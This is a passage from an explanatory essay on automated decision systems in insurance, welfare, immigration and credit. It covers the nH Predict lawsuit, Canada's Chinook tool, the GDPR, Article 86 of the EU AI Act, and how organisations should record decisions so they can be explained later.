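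HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% error rate lawyers and journalists often attribute to nH Predict comes from the families' lawsuit and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But 180 reversals out of 200 would still be a reason to examine a sample of the refusals that were not appealed. An organisation that looked only at how many refusals stood could miss this, because 99.8% of them would stand.

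The families of two deceased patients brought the case in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set the targets to limit its employees' discretion. In February 2025 the judge allowed the families to proceed with their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its own contracts on how it makes coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, in full or in part, six of the families' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents cover how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to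 name their experts. It had not yet decided whether the case could cover other patients. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

### A category that clerks almost never changed

Workers may follow a score even when they have the right to change it and think little of it, as happened in Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk asked questions and chose each answer from a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. GISWatch reports that the software gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points and used the total to choose the profile. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave the least access to help.

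The clerk could replace the software's choice with another profile. In a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz found that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. In *AI Governance in the Public Sector* (2020), Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca attribute the low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and belief that the process was objective.

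The job centres' own views make agreement a less likely explanation. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. People don't usually call a tool useless if its results match their judgement more than 99% of the time.

The 0.58% may also miss some disagreement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how much discretion clerks still needed to use the software. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could have recorded a different obstacle from the list of 22 and got a better result without an override. The file would then have shown an ordinary answer and score, but not the clerk's reason for departing from the system.

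Clerks who accepted the result could hardly explain it, because officials kept the scoring rules secret. Publishing the points would have made a faithful explanation possible, since each person's profile came from a simple sum, but that explanation might not have been convincing. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading*, found that the experts who developed the formula had fitted it to assumptions made in advance rather than to the results of their analysis. A clerk could have said "you lost four points for living in a village" without being able to say why living there should lower the score by that much.

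The system ended because of a different objection. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner argued that parliament should have specified in law which data it could use, and the Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018.

### Refusals from a list

In 2018, some officers in Canada's immigration department built a tool called Chinook in Microsoft Excel because the official case system was slow to load and applications were rising fast. Study permit applications from abroad more than tripled between 2011 and 2019. Chinook puts many applicants on one screen, with a row for each and columns for details such as age, marital status and purpose of visit, but it makes no predictions. It can also show warnings that officers have entered about trends or keywords, and an assistant's summary of the applicant's finances and travel history.

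In an early case, an official told the court that IRCC's Chinook tool let the department process up to 35% more applications, according to *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021). The department's briefing *CIMM* (2024) puts the gain at 18–30%. The time per case is harder to establish. Before Chinook, another official told a parliamentary committee that officers in low-risk offices could decide 40 to 60 applications a day. A committee member calculated that this meant eight to twelve minutes each, according to testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. Processing 35% more would reduce that to between six and nine minutes. But the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures of under two minutes per application in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Chinook's measured gains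 are too small to explain that drop. Other software now sorts applications before an officer sees them, and the earlier and later times per application may not count the same work.

The Chinook program makes no recommendations, so the decision is left to officers. The trouble arises when they have to write down why they refused someone. An officer who decides to refuse picks from a list of grounds, and Chinook's "notes generator" supplies the text. Meurrens's *Chinook* records that officers can edit this text, and that a message on opening the program tells them to write an individual note if the text does not reflect their reasons. But writing a note takes longer than accepting the text, and Chinook does not track whether an officer went back to the full file.

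Abigail Ocran, a Ghanaian, wanted to study business in Calgary, and her uncle in Canada was going to pay. Her refusal letter gave two reasons that seem to contradict each other: the person paying for her studies was too distant a connection, and her family ties to Canada were so strong that she might not leave. Each could be a good reason in somebody's case, and an officer choosing from a list can easily pick both without noticing how they read together.

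Standard wording is sometimes justified, since the same sentence can be true of thousands of applicants who lack the money for their studies. It becomes a problem when an officer could have written it whether they had weighed the evidence or never opened it.

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer, applied to take a management course in Canada. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she wrote in her study plan that the course would help her set up another. The officer refused her application, doubting that the course was a "logical progression" and that she would return home, because her child was coming with her. According to the Federal Court of Canada's *Judgment and Reasons* (2024), the officer did not say why the study plan was unconvincing, or why bringing her child mattered when her husband was staying in Iran. The judge quoted an earlier ruling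 that such reasoning amounts to refusing everyone who travels with a family member. He set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer.

Other judges have taken the same approach. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five rulings from 2023 and 2024. In *Haghshenas*, the judge held that using software does not by itself make a decision unreasonable. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the judge accepted that officers may use standard text but set the refusal aside because its reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the applicant won because the officer had not answered her detailed account of why she was changing career.

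These rulings protect an applicant who can point to evidence that the reasons did not address. They offer much less protection to someone whose file contained little evidence and whose officer never read it, because standard text may then look adequate.

### Notes deleted every day

Chinook also had a "working notes" column, where officers could write reminders while reviewing an application. The department told officers to copy their reasons and any warnings into the official case system and delete the spreadsheet every day. The working notes were not copied. According to Balakrishnan, the department said it required deletion because of the privacy risk and the amount of material it would have to black out before releasing a spreadsheet that covered many people.

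Both concerns are reasonable, but they follow from the decision to put many applicants in one file. A note stored with a single application would not have exposed anyone else's details.

Mehrara argued that the court could not review her refusal properly without this material. The judge disagreed. He compared working notes to sticky notes, considered an officer's passing thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", and found that everything else in the spreadsheet was also in the official system. Her application had no warning attached. The evidence she had sent and the reasons she had received were enough to show the mistake.

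That makes sense for a court, which sets aside a refusal if the written reasons don't support it and need not find out what the officer was thinking. An auditor checking whether officers read study plans would need different evidence, such as a working note saying "plan mentions earlier workshop, check dates". That note would show that the officer had read the plan, even if the final text did not. Once the spreadsheet was deleted, the record no longer showed whether the officer had thought about the case. The judge seems to have recognised this problem, because he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where a warning was attached to the application.

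Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that people who want to know how the government uses such tools should rely on information requests and new legislation rather than court cases. But an information request can't recover a deleted note, so only a change in the department's practice would help with that.

### Reasons sent with the refusal

Applicants refused by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) once had to request the officer's notes or go to court to see them. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department began sending a decision note with most temporary residence refusals in July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals in May 2026. On the same page, IRCC advises people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can request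 the complete version and check whether the department removed anything.

Sending an officer's note sooner does not improve its content. In The PIE News' *Canada* (2025), the lawyer Will Tao described the first notes sent this way as the same boilerplate, without the information about Chinook, sorting and timing that the fuller records contained.

In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter was specific but wrong, describing her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026, citing the Toronto Star). According to the Star, the refusal mentioned that generative AI had supported the processing, which is believed to be a first. The department says officers may not use generative AI to decide applications, though a spokeswoman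 told The Canadian Press that its AI tools write summaries for officers.

Adé could see at once that the reason was false and say what was wrong with it. If the letter had said only that her duties did not match the experience she claimed, she might have spent months guessing which document the officer had found unconvincing. Specific reasons are easier to challenge, which is a strong argument for giving them even when software helps to write them. But the officer has to check them against the file, and that takes some of the time the summary was meant to save.

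Poor reasons can also create more work for the courts. Immigration cases in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, or roughly 640 for each of its 44 judges. Several lawyers told The Canadian Press that hurried decisions were partly to blame. The department disputes this and points to record numbers of decisions and fewer places for immigrants, which would also increase the number of people with a decision to challenge. Winning in court does not guarantee a better answer. One lawyer described an Afghan client who had to go back to court because the second refusal repeated the first almost word for word, including its mistake.

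### Call screeners who had other information

An older, more encouraging example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in 2016 began giving its child-welfare call screeners a score from 1 to 20 for each report of suspected abuse or neglect. The score, calculated from county records, estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home. Screeners decided whether to open an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation on the highest scores.

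For a time, a software fault caused the screening tool to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores it should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. They did not know about the fault and had no explanation of the score that could have revealed it.

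Screeners did have the caller's account, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found through interviews and observation that screeners used such information to decide how much weight to give a score. A screener who has heard that a child has moved in with a grandmother can give a reason for discounting a high score without knowing how the software calculated it. The lung radiologists who recognised a piece of rib inside the tool's circle did much the same.

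These studies describe one group of workers using the first version of the model, which the county replaced in late 2018. Screeners also still followed some scores that were wrong. The tool has remained controversial. Oregon stopped using a similar one in 2022, and the Associated Press reported in early 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

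### What separated these offices?

| Work | Evidence beyond the output | Obstacle to departing or explaining |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx reviews | Patient's file, which doctors did not need to open | Signing in batches |
| nH Predict stays | Patient's condition and medical records | Target of 1% |
| Polish profiling | Interview with the unemployed person | Little time, worry about supervisors, secret scoring |
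| Chinook refusals | Full application in another system | Ready-made text, daily deletion |
| Allegheny calls | Caller's account and county records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores |

Every worker in the table had access to evidence that could have supported an individual reason, so access alone can't explain the differences. Allegheny's screeners had to listen to the caller to do their job. Cigna's doctors could finish a case without opening the file, and Canadian officers could finish one from a row in a spreadsheet. When workers can skip the evidence and the queue is long, some will skip it and have no reason of their own to give.

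Permission to override an output also matters less than the consequences staff face or fear for doing so. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval, yet they overrode scores often enough to catch some errors. Polish clerks needed only to choose another profile but worried about what a supervisor would think. At naviHealth, each override counted against a target. An organisation that wants its staff to be meaningfully involved, as some laws now require, would learn more from what happened to the last few people who overrode an output than from the written rule.

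The remedies also differ. The Canadian department could preserve officers' working notes by changing where they write them, and it could discourage standard wording by asking them to cite one fact from the file with each refusal. Neither change would help at Cigna if its doctors were not opening the files. They would have to either start reading the files, which would take far longer than 1.2 seconds, or let software supply the fact.

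A checker can sometimes use timing to tell whether an officer had no reason based on the file or had one and didn't state it. An officer who signs a refusal one second after the previous one can't have based it on reading the file, whatever the letter contains. One who spends eight minutes on a case may have a good reason but send only a standard sentence. Canada's new decision notes leave out the time, so applicants who receive the same sentence can't tell which kind of refusal they have.

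## What explanation does the law require, and by when?

Canada's immigration department had some freedom over what to leave out of its decision notes. Elsewhere, the law often determines what an organisation must explain, who must explain it, to whom and how soon.

### What must the explanation contain?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. The score showed that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

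An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had explained enough, so she went to a second court. That court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. His answer included the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted the firm to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

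The second court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. The judges added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

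The words "actually applied" make it a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful to the method used. If Dun & Bradstreet reached the real result by some method other than equal weighting, it has to explain that method. A firm that sent customers the coefficients of a LIME surrogate might not meet this requirement, because those coefficients describe an approximation of its model.

American law requires less detail but is more precise about the explanation's form. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. It can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

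The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons when a scoring system made the decision. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another is to use the average among all applicants. With invented figures and a pass mark of 60, the two comparisons can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
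|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Card balances | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 80 |

The applicant lost the most points on credit history (10) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (15) when compared with everyone. The lender may lawfully put either reason first, and she will not normally learn which comparison it made. The choice of baseline also changed the explanation of the held payment.

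The commentary also covers lenders that, like the online retailer, send applications in a middle band of scores to an employee. If the employee refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's own assessment. A list of attributions would therefore be incomplete, and if the employee formed no reasons, the lender would have nothing to add to it.

The EU's AI Act goes further in this direction. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For a refused job application, that should include the system's score and how the recruiter used it.

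Online platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose whether software found the post or made the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the software works.

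### Who owes it, and to whom?

Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the score even though it was the phone company that refused the contract. This follows from the CJEU's December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA only sold scores, and its customers decided whom to lend to. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

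Without this ruling, both companies might have owed the customer little explanation. The bureau could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score worked. The bureau still can't explain the whole decision, because the lender chooses the threshold and knows what else it considered.

The CJEU ruled that a bureau that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

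Under the AI Act, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") must provide the explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR does. In their view, it applies even when a person genuinely made the decision, as long as the system's output was the kind of input that could substantially influence it.

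Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems in most of the categories in the Act's Annex III. These include software for recruiting, marking exams, scoring credit, pricing health and life insurance, deciding on public benefits, ranking emergency calls and sorting emergency patients. The Act partially exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a system's maker can use this exemption, but that an employer or bank can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it only used a high-risk system harmlessly.

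The list excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so the woman who ordered the laptop could not use Article 86. The GDPR might not help her either, because a person decides on orders like hers, and a court might not consider losing a laptop order significant enough. Her case would be much stronger if a bank froze her account. Patients may also have no right to an explanation even when a system is high-risk, because the Act covers many medical devices under Annex I instead.

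Borrowers can also use national laws implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If assessing a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review by a person. The automated processing only has to be part of the assessment, so the lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result.

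### When does a reviewer count?

Under the GDPR, a customer's right to an explanation can depend on whether software alone made the decision. Article 22 prohibits significant decisions made solely by software unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic behind a decision "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. An organisation that has a person make the final decision using the software's score may therefore avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain. That result would be perverse if the person had only seconds to decide and always agreed with the software.

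In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, the largest penalty so far for leaving people out of such decisions. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings temporarily or permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, which helped with the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

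The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and omits temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many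 drivers lost income.

If the authority's facts are right, Uber is an easy case because nobody reviewed the decisions. The bank's reviewers, with 18 seconds per alert, would be harder to judge. European regulators adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when the case calls for it. The National Law Review adds that reviewers need enough information and the ability to depart from the recommendation, and that routine approval is unlikely to be enough.

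None of these tests sets a minimum review time, but time affects whether a reviewer can meet them, because he can't use information he has no time to read. The retailer's fraud analysts, who have almost a minute per order and can escalate, would probably pass these tests. If a doctor signed a refusal every 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, his review would be hard to distinguish from automatic approval, although European law would not apply to Cigna's doctors.

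A low override rate is weaker evidence. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, a careful reviewer will rarely override it. A regulator could learn more by checking what reviewers did when the system was wrong.

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision still counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Rijo explains that British organisations may now generally make significant decisions without such involvement if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them respond and contest it, and providing human intervention. A company that automatically blocked drivers in Britain today might therefore be acting lawfully if it offered these safeguards afterwards.

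The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would let an organisation use software alone even if a person could have made the decision. PPC Land points out that the Uber case would have been different under that text.

### How soon is it due?

| Rule | What someone must explain | From whom, to whom | When |
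|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Company responsible for the decision or score, to the person | Within a month of a request, or three if complex |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The credit assessment and the role of automated processing | Lender to borrower | On request, after an assessment |
| Digital Services Act | Facts, rule and use of automation | Platform to user | By the time the restriction starts |
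| AI Act Article 86 | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Deployer to the person | No deadline in the article |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision | Organisation to the person | After the decision |
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Lender to applicant | 30 days from a complete application, or later on request |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Provider to the people overseeing it | While the system is in use |
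| US rules on clinical software | Basis of a recommendation | Developer to clinician | Before the clinician relies on it |

The first six rows concern the decision subject, and almost all allow days or weeks. Regulation B can allow months, because the lender may send a refusal without reasons if it tells the applicant she can ask for them. If she completes her application on 1 March, the refusal can arrive on 31 March. She then has until 30 May (60 days) to ask for reasons, and the lender has until 29 June (another 30 days) to answer. An employee who spent two minutes on the application in March could be asked about it nearly four months later.

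The Digital Services Act is the exception because it requires the user to receive a statement of reasons by the time the platform removes the post. A moderator with only seconds per post has no time to write one, so the platform will probably have to assemble it from standard text for whichever rule the moderator chose. Such a statement can be accurate about the rule but contain very little about the post, much like the Canadian refusals from a list.

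The start date of Article 86 is not obvious. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, which postponed many duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement applies to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, including Article 14 on human oversight, which is in Section 2. The omnibus does not name Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

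On that wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, does not discuss Article 86 but warns against assuming that everything has been postponed.

However, a rejected job applicant who tried to use Article 86 now might not get an explanation. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules in Section 1 that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. The omnibus also largely exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved is in Section 3, which is also delayed, so the applicant may not know that she could ask for an explanation.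 A court could decide that the right already has some force, but organisations can expect most requests after December 2027.

### Understanding at the moment of deciding

The last two rows of the table are about the reviewer and are based on the assumption that he can understand the output before he acts. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much.

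*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this tendency, automation bias, in a statute. One difficulty is that a maker could easily provide awareness by putting a warning above every score, but this may change little. In the student prediction experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people given such a warning still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people working without the AI.

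Another difficulty is that the maker can build a clear screen with an override button, but the bank or hospital decides how many cases each person handles. The Act does require deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" to include enough time, though how much time is enough would still be unclear.

Article 14 is more specific about software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If the bank's ten reviewers had to do the same for their alerts, at 15 seconds per review, they could complete 7,200 a day instead of 14,400. The Act lets countries waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

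In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests a drug might meet this condition by showing the guideline it applied and the patient's test results, so that a doctor could compare them.

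The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, use in time-critical decisions counts against meeting the condition, because a doctor who has to act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, however clearly the software presents it.

The FDA can regulate software that fails the condition as a device and ask for evidence that it is safe and effective, but the software is still legal. For urgent decisions, testing the software before use therefore partly replaces the doctor's own review. This suits the emergency doctors who preferred an accurate system to one that gives explanations.

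A product that worked like Sepsis Watch would probably fail the condition even if the decision were not urgent, because it shows a nurse a coloured card without reasons. The clot detector could not qualify however good its explanations were, because the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

The AI Act also requires accuracy and testing, so it does not rely entirely on the overseer. But it has no equivalent of the FDA's inference that a person in a hurry can't review the output. An emergency service could buy a system that fully meets Article 14 and then give its staff only ten seconds to review the output on each call.

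### Do these explanations help people contest decisions?

An organisation can give every explanation the law requires and still leave a person unable to challenge the decision. The commentary to Regulation B, for example, does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short. She could correct a wrong date, but she would not know how long a residence would have been enough.

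BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, warns in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" unless regulators issue clear guidelines. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and sends her an accurate list of how much each factor affected her score. She learns that her income and address lowered it, but not whether anyone tested the system on people like her or whether the employee handling her case had time to consider it. BEUC wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to include enough information for people like her to recognise a breach of the law.

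BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on which right she wants to use. She needs to see a mistake to correct it, and to see which factors counted if she wants to challenge discrimination. A counterfactual such as "with five more years at your address, we would have lent to you" helps a borrower whose address history is wrong. Discrimination is harder to challenge from one letter, because a borrower arguing that the rule treats immigrants unfairly would need to know how it affected other people.

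The CJEU has already rejected explanations that are only technically correct. It held that the main purpose of the right in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, so a formula that the customer can't follow doesn't satisfy the law. The ruling does not help an American applicant whose notice says "length of residence", because it only covers decisions under the GDPR. Its relevance to Article 86 is less certain, though BEUC argues that the same interpretation should apply there.

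The ruling's usefulness also depends on how it is enforced. The Austrian customer won in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still deciding what the firm had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. Later cases may go faster. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

BEUC's own recommendation has a similar weakness. BEUC advises people to ask for an explanation first and then, if the answer suggests a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. But Wendehorst and Dorffner find it unclear how far this complaint procedure counts as a legal remedy.

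Another reply is that people do not have to contest decisions alone. The Uber case began with drivers who wanted to know why the platform had blocked them. According to Sterling, the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped them request data about the decisions. More than 170 drivers then took part in a complaint that a French human rights organisation filed in 2020. An explanation too technical for one driver to understand may still be useful as evidence, because a specialist can find patterns in the records. That is a reason to make detailed information available on request, alongside the short explanation that the CJEU requires.

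The fine came six years after that complaint, but the drivers had lost their income immediately. PersonalData.io is now preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. Many people never ask, and in a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when software makes a decision about them.

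## What must be recorded so that a decision can be explained later?

A company that has to explain a decision months later can use only the information that it or its suppliers kept. Often several organisations each hold part of that information.

### Five contributors to one decision

In the earlier example, a bank held a payment because it scored 0.80, above the threshold of 0.50. Suppose the bank buys its scores from a vendor, the vendor gets its device data from another company, and a reviewer at the bank then declined the payment.

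| Contributor | Contribution | What the others may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | "New device" | How it recognises a device and how often it is wrong |
| Score vendor | 0.80 | The model, its version and the baseline for its explanations |
| Bank's risk team | Threshold of 0.50 | Why it chose that level |
| Bank's policy team | Rule: decline a held foreign payment unless the customer has registered a trip | Why the rule exists and who can waive it |
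| Reviewer | "Decline", after 17 seconds | What he noticed and why he clicked |

Suppose also that the supplier mistook the customer's existing phone for a new one after she reinstalled the bank's app. With correct data, the payment would have scored 0.30 and gone through. If the customer had registered her trip, the reviewer could also have released the payment. Nobody in the table could tell her both of these things, because the reviewer doesn't know how the supplier recognises phones and the supplier doesn't know that anyone declined a payment.

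*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies in such a chain keep their knowledge of risks to themselves mostly for commercial reasons. Some risks also arise only when their products interact, so no single company could have warned the others. Each company can also give a language model its own instructions, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), companies and users are often unaware of the instructions that others added. Outsiders can't easily work out who was involved, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds little documentation of the relationships between these organisations.

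*Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the flow of data through every system that contributes to a decision. The bank could apply this by sending the same case number with each request, so that the supplier and the vendor store their records under it. A checker could then match the records without any company handing over its whole database.

### Why running the case again fails

Suppose the customer complains three months later and a checker runs the payment through the system again. The score is now 0.30 because her phone has become familiar. The checker might conclude that the reviewer declined a payment the system had scored as safe. But the original score was 0.80, and the bank has since overwritten the input that produced it.

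Restoring the old input may not be enough. If the vendor has retrained its model, the same payment may score 0.62. If the bank has raised its threshold to 0.85, even the original score would no longer hold the payment. If the bank has redesigned the reviewers' screen, nobody may know whether reviewers could see the line about the device without scrolling. The European rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet give courts and regulators a way to overcome a claim of trade secrecy, but they don't help if the vendor has deleted the old version.

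In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, the instructions and settings in force during the conversation, any emergency fixes, and the name of whoever approved them. They write that many organisations would have to piece this information together from configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and emails.

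A language model may give a different answer even if nobody has changed anything. Engineers can set its "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. But the server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A different order can change the result slightly because of rounding. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

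The company also showed that engineers can prevent the problem. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it got identical answers from a small model in 1,000 runs, but the server's output fell by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method that reduces output less by guaranteeing repeatable answers only for the requests that need them. But the bank would have to use it for every payment decision, because it can't know in advance which customers will complain, and a repeatable run today might not match an unrepeatable one from three months ago.

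Storing the original answer takes far fewer resources than reproducing it later, and it is enough to show what the reviewer saw. Running the model again is still useful for testing how consistent that answer is. If the model recommends holding the payment in only 11 of 20 runs, the original recommendation to hold it was partly due to chance.

### What to put in the record

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that someone with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it as far as possible and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The table lists the answers for the declined payment, along with the reviewer's screen and working conditions, which the ten questions do not cover.

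| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, and who raised it | Is this payment fraudulent? Raised by the vendor's score |
| Why it needed a decision | A high score is not proof of fraud |
| Inputs | New device, foreign merchant, large amount, no registered trip; source and time received for each |
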